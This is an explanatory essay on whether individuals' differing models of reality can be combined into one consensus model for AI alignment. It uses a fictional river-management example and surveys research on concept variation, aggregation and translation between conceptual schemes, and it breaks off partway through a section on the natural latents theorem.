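# Can people's subjective models of reality be combined into a consensus model that an AI could be aligned to?

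## What is a consensus model of reality, and why would an AI need one?

A consensus model of reality is a single explicit account of how things are and how they work that represents the differing accounts held by members of a group. Fisheries scientists already build such models from what fishers and managers know, and statisticians estimate them from questionnaires. A consensus model could be useful to an AI that acts on behalf of many people, because the AI has to act on some picture of the facts and those people do not share one.

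According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality, on which they can try out actions before taking them. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. AI researchers now call such a model a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition fits people as well as machines. A world model can be good even if it leaves out nearly everything, as a weather model does.

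Any world model needs a set of things, categories and relations to express it. Computer scientists call this set an ontology, a word they took from philosophy, where it means a theory of what exists. *Ontology* (Gruber, 2009) defines the computing term as a set of representational primitives (typically classes, attributes and relationships) for modelling some domain. Someone whose ontology contains only "fish" cannot ask a question that distinguishes wild fish from hatchery fish.

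People also have different priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing new evidence. The rules of probability determine how evidence should change a prior, but they allow almost any prior to begin with. Suppose two people wonder whether low water is killing the fish in a river, and a survey finds dead young fish in a warm pool, which is three times as likely if low water is to blame as if it isn't. If one person began at 80% and the other at 10%, they should move to about 92% and 25%, so they still disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

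### Beliefs, values and a river

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with people and their values. Researchers agree on roughly that much, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), while their more exact definitions are "diverse and often shallow", where they give any. Most of the discussion concerns values. But values alone do not pick out an action, and the standard formula of decision theory makes it plain why. The expected value of an action *a* is

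EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and V(*o*) is its value. What a person cares about goes into V. What a person thinks the world is like goes into P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker should take it. If the forecast is 0.4 instead, leaving it scores 6, so the walker should leave it, even though the walker's values are the same.

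In an invented case with more people, an AI controls the water in a river for forty anglers, nine farmers and one biologist. Fish numbers have fallen, and this summer the AI can either cut irrigation, so that more water stays in the river, or leave irrigation alone and stock the river with hatchery fish. Everyone assigns the same values: 100 points for a recovered fish population, −20 for the crops lost by cutting irrigation, and −10 for stocking. They disagree about how the river would respond to each option.

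| Whose model | Why the fish are declining | Chance of recovery if irrigation is cut | Expected value | Chance of recovery if stocked | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglers | Too few adults remain to breed | 0.4 | 20 | 0.6 | 50 |
| Farmers | Cormorants eat them | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Biologist | Low, warm water kills the young | 0.9 | 70 | 0.1 | 0 |

The anglers want to stock fish, and the biologist wants to cut irrigation. The farmers expect neither to achieve much, so they prefer stocking because it is cheaper. The AI already has a perfect account of everyone's values, so learning more about those values would not help it here.

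The separation of beliefs from values is less clean than the table suggests, because the meaning of "recovered" depends on the speaker's ontology. If the biologist means a population of wild fish that breeds unaided, and the anglers mean plenty of fish to catch, then the agreed 100 points apply to two different outcomes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes the same problem within a single agent. A machine that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its physics is replaced with quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything until someone translates it.

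### Why people's models matter to an AI

An AI could try to ignore all these people and model the river for itself, and a capable AI will have a model anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The proof includes an algorithm for extracting that model. The algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, and each choice shows which sub-goal is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability that the environment will move from one state to another. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer chains of sub-goals. For a transition with a true probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent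 performs optimally on goals 51 steps deep.

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can observe all of a finite environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent can pass the test while knowing little about rare transitions, such as a river's floods, and an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal any model. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI's model resembles anybody else's.

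That becomes a problem as soon as the AI tries to learn what people want by watching them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place but does not know she could reach it through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes Alice sees the city as it is will conclude that she likes fast food.

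They then simulated the situation in small grid mazes, where some walkers knew about the shortcuts and others thought they were walls. One program inferred only the walker's preferences and assumed the walker planned with the true map. It inferred with high confidence, but wrongly, that walkers who didn't know about the shortcuts preferred the goal they could reach. A program that inferred the walker's map and preferences together got the preference right, even though the walker had reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A hundred human participants, given the same routes, reasoned much as the joint program did. The experiment shows that the error can occur and can be corrected, but because these are toy mazes with one possible misconception each, it gives little evidence of how often the error would occur in a city.

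In the accompanying mathematics, the possible loss from ignoring the walker's map grows with the gap between that map and the true one, multiplied by γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before it. The multiplier is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so a small misreading of someone's beliefs can lead to a much larger loss when the future counts for more.

Direct feedback from people has the same weakness as observed behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what human evaluators believe an AI system has done to interpret their ratings properly. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that people and machines must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values.

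These are good arguments for modelling each person, but they don't show that the models should be merged. An AI could keep fifty separate models of fifty people and consult the right one whenever it needed to interpret somebody. The case for merging them is that there is only one river, so the AI cannot cut irrigation for the biologist and leave it alone for the anglers. To compare the expected value of cutting irrigation with that of leaving it alone, the AI needs one set of probabilities. It could take those probabilities from the best available science and only its values from the people, a rival proposal that needs no consensus on facts.

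### The problem as a function

Put abstractly, the task is to find a function that takes the models of *n* people and returns one:

F(M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ) = M*

The notation leaves out nearly all the difficulty. Before computing F, someone has to decide what counts as a model, whose models to include, how to elicit them, how to combine them, and what would make the result fair. Fisheries researchers have been making these decisions for years, so their work shows what the decisions look like in practice.

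For *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (2021), Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray collected models of the western Baltic cod fishery from 33 people: fishers, managers, scientists, campaigners and tourism representatives. Each model was a map of causes. Each person named the things that mattered and drew arrows between them, and each arrow had a strength from −1 to +1. This format suits interviews, but a strength of 0.6 is not a probability of 0.6, and using such a map in the expected-value formula would require further assumptions.

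The researchers then chose the participants, taking only people with a German affiliation and more than five years' involvement with the fishery. This excluded trainees and any Danish crew working the same sea. The researchers gave reasons for both rules, but many studies do not explain such choices. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of research on fishers' local knowledge in which nearly 80% of the past decade's interview studies gave no justification for their sample size.

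The way researchers elicit and process people's maps also affects the result. In the Baltic study, interviewees chose their own concepts, so the researchers had to decide which different words meant the same thing before they could compare the maps. They sent the digitised maps back to the interviewees for checking. They also made every map the same size by adding the concepts a person had not mentioned, with no arrows attached. This is reasonable for measuring distances between maps, but it would be risky as a step towards a merged model, because it treats a person who never thought of cormorants like a person who thought about them and decided they were harmless.

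The next choice is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many models into one. If the AI on the river takes a plain average over all fifty people, the irrigation cut has a 0.374 chance of success and an expected value of 17.4, while stocking has a 0.518 chance and an expected value of 41.8, so the AI stocks the river. If it gives the three groups equal weight instead, the cut has a 0.5 chance and an expected value of 30, while stocking has a 0.3 chance and an expected value of 20, so the AI cuts irrigation. Both procedures are averages that a reasonable person could defend.

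Something similar happens with real data. In *A long road to shared understanding*, Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues describe a test of whether a crowd can match trained scientists, using more than 200 anglers' models of a pike fishery that were gathered in 2010 for another purpose. The average of these models came close to the experts' understanding. But in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) found that averaging a larger sample of individuals' models could give worse results than averaging a smaller one, and that the effect reversed when they averaged within each type of stakeholder first and then across types.

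The most developed list of fairness requirements comes from work on values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, want any target for aligning an AI to be legitimate (the people it affects recognise and endorse it), robust against a resourceful outsider who tries to sway it, and auditable by people. It should also be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour, carry over to new situations, and improve as more people take part. They tested their procedure on 500 Americans, and 89% thought the result fair, even if their own value had not come out on top. Most of the list carries over to models of fact, but a model of fact must also be accurate, because all fifty people on the river could endorse a model under which the fish die.

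### Four meanings of "consensus"

Much confusion comes from the word itself, which people use for at least four different things.

A consensus model can mean a model of only what everyone already accepts. In the river example, that includes the decline in fish and the cost of each action. Nobody could object to such a model, but it contains no explanation of why the fish are dying, so it cannot guide the choice of action.

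A consensus model can mean a weighted combination of people's models. The classic case is a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton found that their collective estimate was within 1% of the truth. A combination always gives an answer, but it may be one that nobody holds. It could give the irrigation cut a 0.5 chance of working even though no one on the river believes that. Some researchers still call the result a consensus model. In *Development and analyses of stakeholder driven conceptual models*, a study of fisheries in the US Caribbean, the "consensus model" draws on 29 group models from over 230 participants, and the researchers take its large number of components as a sign of how diverse the fisheries are.

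A statistician may use "consensus" to mean an answer key inferred from patterns of agreement. The statistician asks a group many questions without knowing the right answers, and treats people who agree with the others more often as more likely to know what the group knows. A person's competence is the estimated chance that they know the group's answer rather than guess it, and the answers of more competent people count for more. This works well when the group shares a body of knowledge. But on the river, the method would probably rate forty like-minded anglers as competent and the lone biologist as a poor guesser.

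Finally, consensus can mean what people *would* accept after sharing what they know: the biologist's temperature records, the farmers' counts of cormorants, the anglers' catches. This is the most attractive meaning but the hardest to establish, because that conversation mostly has not happened. An AI would have to predict where people would end up, and those who start at 80% and 10% will not agree after one survey.

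### Consensus reality and its critics

The older phrase "consensus reality", which has a worse reputation, refers to the version of reality that a community generally agrees on, such as a religious account of existence in a society where one faith dominates or a broadly scientific one in a secular society. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argued in the 1960s that societies construct the reality their members take for granted. People who use the phrase often mean it as a criticism, and surrealists saw consensus reality itself as something to undermine. The psychologist Charles Tart preferred "conditioned reality", arguing that nobody asks people whether they consent to the version they grow up with. Realists object that there is only one reality and that only beliefs about it vary.

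A consensus *model* can avoid the realists' objection, since it is only a model and may be wrong. Tart's complaint is harder to answer, because someone whose model is overruled in the merging still has to live with an AI that acts on the consensus.

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, turns this distrust into a theory of alignment. Takahashi argues that people who watch the same event try to estimate different things. One sees a safety risk where another sees a civil-rights issue, and each is sensitive to errors the other would miss, a sensitivity that would be lost if their models were merged. Takahashi would instead have AI translate between world models and keep track of what each translation loses, so that alignment becomes a matter of "processability, not agreement". The river example gives this some support, because an average over all fifty people would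 give almost no weight to the biologist's view about warm water, and the biologist may be right. But Takahashi's proposal is so far a research programme, and translating between models does not determine which of the two actions to take. The AI must still decide by July whether to cut irrigation, and either choice means treating some probabilities as good enough to act on.

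## How much do people's models of reality differ?

The anglers and the biologist on the river give different probabilities and mean different things by "recovered". A merging procedure that handles one kind of difference may miss the other.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, call the first kind divergence: two people give different answers to the same question. If A and B assign probabilities to a statement S, the simplest measure is the distance between them:

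divergence = |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|

Between the anglers' 0.4 and the biologist's 0.9 for the irrigation cut, the divergence is 0.5.

The second kind is representational mismatch, which Oktar and colleagues call misalignment. Here two people carve up or relate things differently, whether or not their answers differ. Researchers can't inspect a person's categories directly, so they usually ask how similar the person finds each pair of things in some domain. They then correlate one person's ratings with another's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings follow the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose an angler and the biologist rate four things on the river from 0 to 10:

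| Pair | Angler | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Wild trout and stocked trout | 9 | 4 |
| Wild trout and cormorant | 2 | 7 |
| Wild trout and irrigation pump | 1 | 1 |
| Stocked trout and cormorant | 2 | 3 |
| Stocked trout and irrigation pump | 1 | 6 |
| Cormorant and irrigation pump | 6 | 1 |

The angler sorts what is in the river into fish and things that kill fish, while the biologist sorts it into what belongs there and what people have added. Their ratings correlate at about −0.2, yet both may think there is an 80% chance of fewer trout next year, in which case the divergence between their forecasts would be zero.

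People can hold different models of reality and still make similar predictions. Galileo held that the sun was at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII held that the Earth was, but early sun-centred and earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear. Anyone who had asked the two men only about eclipses would have concluded that they agreed. The mismatch does no harm until someone needs a prediction on which the models differ, and an AI that plans new actions will need such predictions more often than someone compiling an almanac.

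Oktar and colleagues use vaccine mandates to show that divergence can also occur without any measured mismatch. Two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research but disagree about making them compulsory, because only one of them trusts researchers. Another two may disagree about whether scientists or profit-seeking companies develop vaccines, yet both favour a mandate because each trusts the institution they have in mind. Trust in researchers is part of how people represent the matter, so the first pair's representations do differ, but that difference wasn't measured. Two people with no mismatch in anything relevant would have to agree, provided they also reasoned alike. But people can agree despite a mismatch, as the astronomers show.

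### How many versions of a finch

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge animals and half politicians. Each person in the animal half got one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals, and chose which animal in each pair was more similar to the target. For example, they might choose whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to a finch. Every question appeared twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

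People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but different people agreed 50% of the time on average. Marti and colleagues conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical judgment.

That 50% is about as low as simple agreement can go, because each question had only two possible answers. If a share p of people choose the first, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. Even a 70–30 split produces only 58% agreement. The figures for individual concepts, which go down to 33%, must therefore reflect some other way of counting. The contrast with the 88% matters more, because it shows that people weren't guessing and that on many questions they held steadily to opposite answers. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, give one example from these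 data, that 55% of people thought a seal was more like a penguin than a whale.

Marti and colleagues sorted people into clusters to infer concepts from their answers, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. They used a method known as a Chinese restaurant process, in which guests enter a restaurant one by one and each either joins a table, most likely a crowded one, or starts a new table. This process alone tends to produce a few big tables. But people at the same table should also answer alike, allowing for the slips that the repeated questions revealed, so someone whose answers fit no existing table tends to end up at a new one. A computer reseats everybody hundreds of times until the arrangement settles, and each occupied table then counts as one version of the concept.

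With samples of up to about 100 people per target, this gave 5 to 13 versions of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. Samples this small miss rare versions, so the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not observed. Its basic form adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the count, where f₁ is the number of versions held by exactly one person in the sample and f₂ is the number held by exactly two. If a sample contains ten versions, four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the formula adds about four more that nobody in the sample holds. Using a refined form of the formula, the researchers estimated as many as 50 versions in the whole population.

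Such totals give rare versions as much weight as common ones. The chance that two random people share a version is more useful for merging people's models. It ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. So most pairs of people have the same concept of some animals, at least as measured by 36 questions, but not of any politician.

The participants had little idea how many people agreed with them. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost none to about 80%, they guessed that around two thirds of people would answer as they did. Most believed they were in the majority even when hardly anyone agreed with them. Their guesses rose only on the questions with the highest agreement.

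People can do better than that in other tasks. In *Shades of confusion* (Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), 485 people chose colours for words such as "lemon" and "fairness", and said how strongly they expected others to share each choice. Their expectations tracked real agreement fairly well. When pairs then had to communicate words using only colours, they did badly at first on words with variable associations but improved quickly as they settled on conventions. People may predict agreement better for colours because a colour for "fairness" feels like a personal choice, while a seal's resemblance to a penguin feels like a fact about seals. If so, people will be least aware of mismatches in the beliefs that feel factual to them, which are the beliefs a consensus model of facts would draw on.

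### Why the numbers are less bleak than they look

The second experiment by Marti and colleagues shows more clearly what people disagree about. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. As in the first experiment, people were consistent with themselves (86% of the time), and the clustering found several versions of each concept, with 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. But almost everyone agreed on many features, such as that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and that Donald Trump is rich and not humble. They split over whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Some of that disagreement may come from different standards for "graceful" rather than different ideas about seals.

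People mostly agree on the plain physical facts in that list, which helps in building a consensus model of the facts. The clusters help too, because an aggregation rule could represent each of a dozen recurring versions of the concept of a finch, but would have nothing shared to combine if each person's concept were private. However, the experiments probably undercount the versions, since all the participants were in the United States and answered a limited set of questions.

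The differences are also somewhat consistent from one topic to another. Duan and Lupyan asked people questions such as whether a lamb is more like a rat, a fellow mammal, or a rooster, a fellow farm animal. Some people relied mostly on biological kind, while others gave more weight to where and how animals live. In a second group of 80 people, those who grouped animals by kind tended to do the same for man-made things, such as matching a train with a motorcycle instead of a platform, although the correlation was a moderate 0.33. In a game where one person gave three one-word clues and another guessed the target, pairs with similar preferences did slightly better, but only if both preferred to group by kind.

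Whether people judge a lamb to be more like a rat or a rooster depends partly on what comes to mind first, so two people with the same knowledge of lambs could answer differently. Similar mismatches seem to affect answers to factual questions, such as this one from a US Census Bureau survey: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Duan and Lupyan describe follow-up research in which about half of the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the rest had counted all puffs. For 54%, a single puff was enough to count a cigarette as smoked, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give opposite answers, and pooling the answers would mean averaging replies to different questions.

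People's judgments also vary in clear cases, not only in borderline ones like a single puff. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, had 253 people adjust cartoon faces in relay, each changing one feature, to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Then 684 other people rated the results. When they judged whether a face looked positive or negative overall, they disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But when they rated how *happy* a face looked, their ratings varied more for the plainly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, because they recognised the same smile but disagreed about how much happiness it showed.

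A newer approach lets people describe concepts in their own words. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, collected short definitions of nine everyday concepts from 125 people. They used a language model to turn each definition into a list of 768 numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings get similar lists. On their scale of sharedness, identical definitions score 1, but in practice even unrelated things score well above zero. Two people's definitions of "jacket" scored 0.847 on average, and their definitions of "plant" scored 0.787. For comparison, a definition of "rose" and a definition of "jacket" score about 0.67, and "rose" and "flower" score about 0.80. So two people's definitions of "plant" are, on average, slightly less similar than a definition of "rose" and a definition of "flower".

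Once again, most of the variation in distances (65% to 73%) came from individuals whose definitions were consistently closer to, or further from, everyone else's. This could reflect unusual writing styles as well as unusual concepts, so Durstewitz and Buehler checked whether a person's definition could predict which of two examples that person would find more typical, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small potted orchid for "plant". A person's own definition predicted their choice 63% of the time and another participant's definition did so 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the definitions' predictive power therefore came from what participants had in common, and only a small part from individual differences.

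### Seeing differently

People's models of reality can differ in what they perceive, even before they describe it in words. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because people disagreed about its colours. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to name the two colours in their own words. 57% said blue and black, 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else. When people picked matching colours from a full palette, those who had said "white and gold" chose whiter and more golden colours for the same parts of the picture, so the disagreement was not caused by their choice of words.

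People probably see different colours because their visual systems have different priors about the light. An object's apparent colour depends on the light falling on it, so the visual system has to correct for that light, and this photograph gives few clues about it. People whose visual systems treat the light as bluish, like the sky, discount the blue and see white and gold, while those whose visual systems treat it as warm, like a lamp, see blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but people who see white and gold tend to judge the light in the photograph as bluer. The priors may come from experience. Women and older people saw white and gold more often, and the researchers suggest that they may spend more of their waking hours in daylight.

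The researchers then placed the dress in scenes with obvious warm or cool lighting and showed them to 1,127 people. Most saw the colours you would expect under that lighting, whatever they had seen before. Giving everyone the same context mostly removed an involuntary difference in perception. That won't always happen, because people who disagree about which hypotheses a piece of evidence supports can move further apart after seeing it.

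Much larger gaps in perception may exist between societies. The Coffer illusion is a pattern in which viewers can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the UK and US saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. Both shapes are in the picture, so neither group is wrong. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared people from the UK and US, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages on several illusions. It found profound differences, including in effects that psychologists had assumed to be universal.

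Other psychologists doubt that culture has so much influence on vision. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) re-examines the most famous case, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. It argues against an old theory that people learn the illusion from living among the straight edges and corners of buildings, and extends many of its objections to other classic illusions. In Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Amir urges researchers who attribute a perceptual difference to culture to think hard about what they are measuring. The Coffer result could reflect what people attend to first more than what they are able to see. Attention would still matter for a consensus model, because people asked to list what is important in a fishery can only report what they notice.

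### Languages and drawings

Differences in ontology between speakers of different languages seem moderate. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) analysed Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Relationships between meanings varied less across languages within a domain than between domains. For example, speakers of different languages would relate fruits to each other in much the same way, but differ more over how fruit relates to family or religion. Concrete meanings also varied less than abstract ones. If people's wider models follow the same pattern, it would be easier to build a consensus within topics such as rivers or farming than on how those topics relate.

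In *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures*, Ke and De Deyne (2024) asked 152 students at an Australian university, some native English speakers and others native Chinese speakers, to rate how strongly other words go with each of 42 English nouns. They found strong evidence that the two groups' meanings differed for 40 of the nouns. For "satire", a cluster of mostly English speakers gave high ratings to words such as "comedy" and "funny", while a cluster of mostly Chinese speakers stressed "mean", "rude" and "cruel". On average, though, a noun split into only 1.83 concepts, and 13 nouns did not split at all. Students with better English also gave more English-like ratings, so some of the gap reflects how well people knew the language rather than how they saw the world.

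Different vocabularies don't necessarily mean different concepts. *Do words reveal concepts?* describes an experiment in which English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese speakers watched videos of people moving about, named the movements and judged how similar they were. When the researchers combined the evidence across the groups, the names and the similarity judgments indicated the same underlying concepts, which differed from the ones the languages' vocabularies would suggest.

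Drawings let researchers compare people's concepts almost without words. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino et al., 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches from 236 countries and territories, made in an online game that gave players 20 seconds to draw one of 344 things. It grouped the sketches by appearance and found a median of two recurring forms per concept, with one for doughnuts and nine for watermelons. Countries whose players drew alike formed recognisable regions, such as South America and post-Soviet Eurasia. The similarities between countries' drawings matched cultural distances in the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs, 32% more closely than word-based comparisons did.

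The dataset is large, but people can draw the same thing in different forms without having different concepts of it. Drawings of fish split into two forms because some people draw them facing left and others facing right, which doesn't reflect different beliefs about fish. Drawings of pizza split into slices and whole pizzas, but people who draw a slice know that pizzas are round. The sample also leans heavily towards people with internet access and spare time, and 41% of the sketches came from the United States.

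The figures of five to 13 versions of an animal, 1.83 concepts per noun and two forms per drawing measure different things. Each depends on the questions asked, the clustering method and how different two people must be before they count as having different concepts. The designer of a consensus model would have to set that threshold to suit the model's purpose. For a river AI, people who picture trout facing opposite ways can count as sharing a concept, but people who disagree about whether hatchery fish are trout probably can't.

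### What the measures miss

Nearly all of this evidence concerns nouns and pictures, while the river AI needs to know what people think causes what. An angler and a biologist could give the same answer to every similarity question, such as whether trout resemble salmon more than cormorants do, and still disagree about whether warm water kills young fish. The causal maps from the Baltic cod fishery come closer to what the AI needs, but the sample was small.

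Two groups' similarity judgments can also correlate fairly well when the structures of those judgments don't match. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compares how people with typical colour vision and people with red–green colour deficiency judge the similarity of colours. The two groups' judgments correlate at 0.57. But a stricter method, which ignores the colours' labels and matches one group's colours to the other's from the pattern of similarities alone, got only 7.53% of the matches right.

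Even the stricter method compares only relations between colours. Suppose one person sees red the way another sees green, and the rest of their colours are rearranged to match. Both would still say that red is more like purple than like green, and all their similarity judgments could be the same. Oktar and colleagues think such a difference doesn't hinder communication or collaboration, and they are surely right about traffic lights or trout. The difference is harder to dismiss when the fact in question is itself an experience, such as how much a medical procedure hurts. Two patients who both rate their pain at 6 out of 10 have a divergence of zero, and they may also rank every other pain they have known in the same order, but neither result shows that the procedure hurt them equally.

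## Can different models be translated into common terms?

The anglers and the biologist mean different things by "recovered", so averaging their 0.4 with his or her 0.9 would combine the chances of two different events. Most rules for merging models assume a shared vocabulary, so somebody has to match the terms first. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether that is always possible.

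### Planets, rabbits and yawls

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, thought that different models sometimes can't be translated into common terms. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he kept finding passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense, until he realised that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Kuhn later called theories whose terms differ in this way "incommensurable", a word from Greek geometry for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square.

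The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* uses the word "planet" as an example. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. A follower of Ptolemy could not simply add the Copernican categories to the old ones. Kuhn held that each kind brings its own laws and expectations, so two kinds within one theory can overlap only if one contains the other, as mammals include dogs. Anyone who counted the sun as both a Ptolemaic planet and a Copernican star would expect it to circle the earth and the earth to circle it.

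Kuhn insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories. He eventually decided that historians learn the language of an old theory as a bilingual person does, keeping it separate from their own instead of translating it. That suits a historian, but the designer of a consensus model wants a single model, and learning several separately doesn't produce one.

The angler's and the biologist's vocabularies are easier to combine than Ptolemy's and Copernicus's. A merged model can label a cormorant both a fish-killer, as the angler does, and something that belongs on the river, as the biologist does, because the two labels are compatible. The obstacle Kuhn described arises only when two classifications are tied to conflicting laws.

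The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that evidence can settle how to translate even ordinary words. In his example, a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit those occasions, since nobody sees a rabbit without seeing parts of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but could keep either translation, whatever the answer, by translating "same" differently. *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) explains that the argument assumes that observable behaviour is the only evidence about meaning, and that it is not enough to single out one ontology.

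According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine judged communication by whether conversation runs smoothly and people can often predict each other's responses. He did not conclude that people fail to understand each other. Both translations of "gavagai" could pass his test, so the puzzle seems fairly harmless in the river example. An AI that took "trout" to mean undetached trout parts, and adjusted its reading of every other word to fit, would forecast the same catches and choose the same action.

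Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, started from the same kind of evidence as Quine but used it to argue against the idea that people could have wholly different concepts. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes together, because finding either one requires the other. Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and admires the handsome "yawl", a similar two-masted boat whose smaller mast stands in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the boat, but if their eyesight is good and their view is clear, they more likely use the word "yawl" differently. The interpreter can conclude this only by assuming that the companion is right about nearly everything else in view. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought interpretation could not begin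 without it.

It follows that nobody could have good reason to call another speaker's concepts radically different. A listener who could translate nothing would have no reason to think the sounds were a language, and anyone who can translate enough to find a disagreement already shares a great deal with the speaker. The anglers and the biologist can disagree about irrigation only because they agree about what a river is, which animals are fish, when summer comes, and thousands of other ordinary things.

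So people who can understand what they disagree about already share a large part of a model, which gives the designer of a consensus model a starting point. But the shared part may not be useful, since everyone on the river can agree that fish live in water without agreeing on anything about why they die. Davidson also refused to conclude that all speakers share one scheme. He argued that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

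Davidson also conceded that no evidence can force an interpreter to attribute a difference to beliefs rather than concepts. Suppose a farmer denies that the river is low this year and the biologist insists that it is. If they have different beliefs about the water level, an aggregation rule should combine their answers. If they mean different things by "low", someone should translate the answers first, and the disagreement may disappear. Davidson's remedy is to enlarge what the two sides share, which here could mean asking both what they think the gauge at the bridge reads.

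### The natural latents theorem

Davidson's argument concerns speakers, but an AI might speak fluent English while the internal model behind its words categorizes the world differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that this is unlikely, because the structure of the world leads many kinds of minds to roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. They then prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

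The theorem is about latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. Suppose Alice has a coin that may be lopsided. She tosses it 2,000 times and calls the first 1,000 results X₁ and the last 1,000 X₂. Her latent variable, Λ, is the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads), and before the first toss she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

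Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts of the data are independent of each other once the latent variable is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

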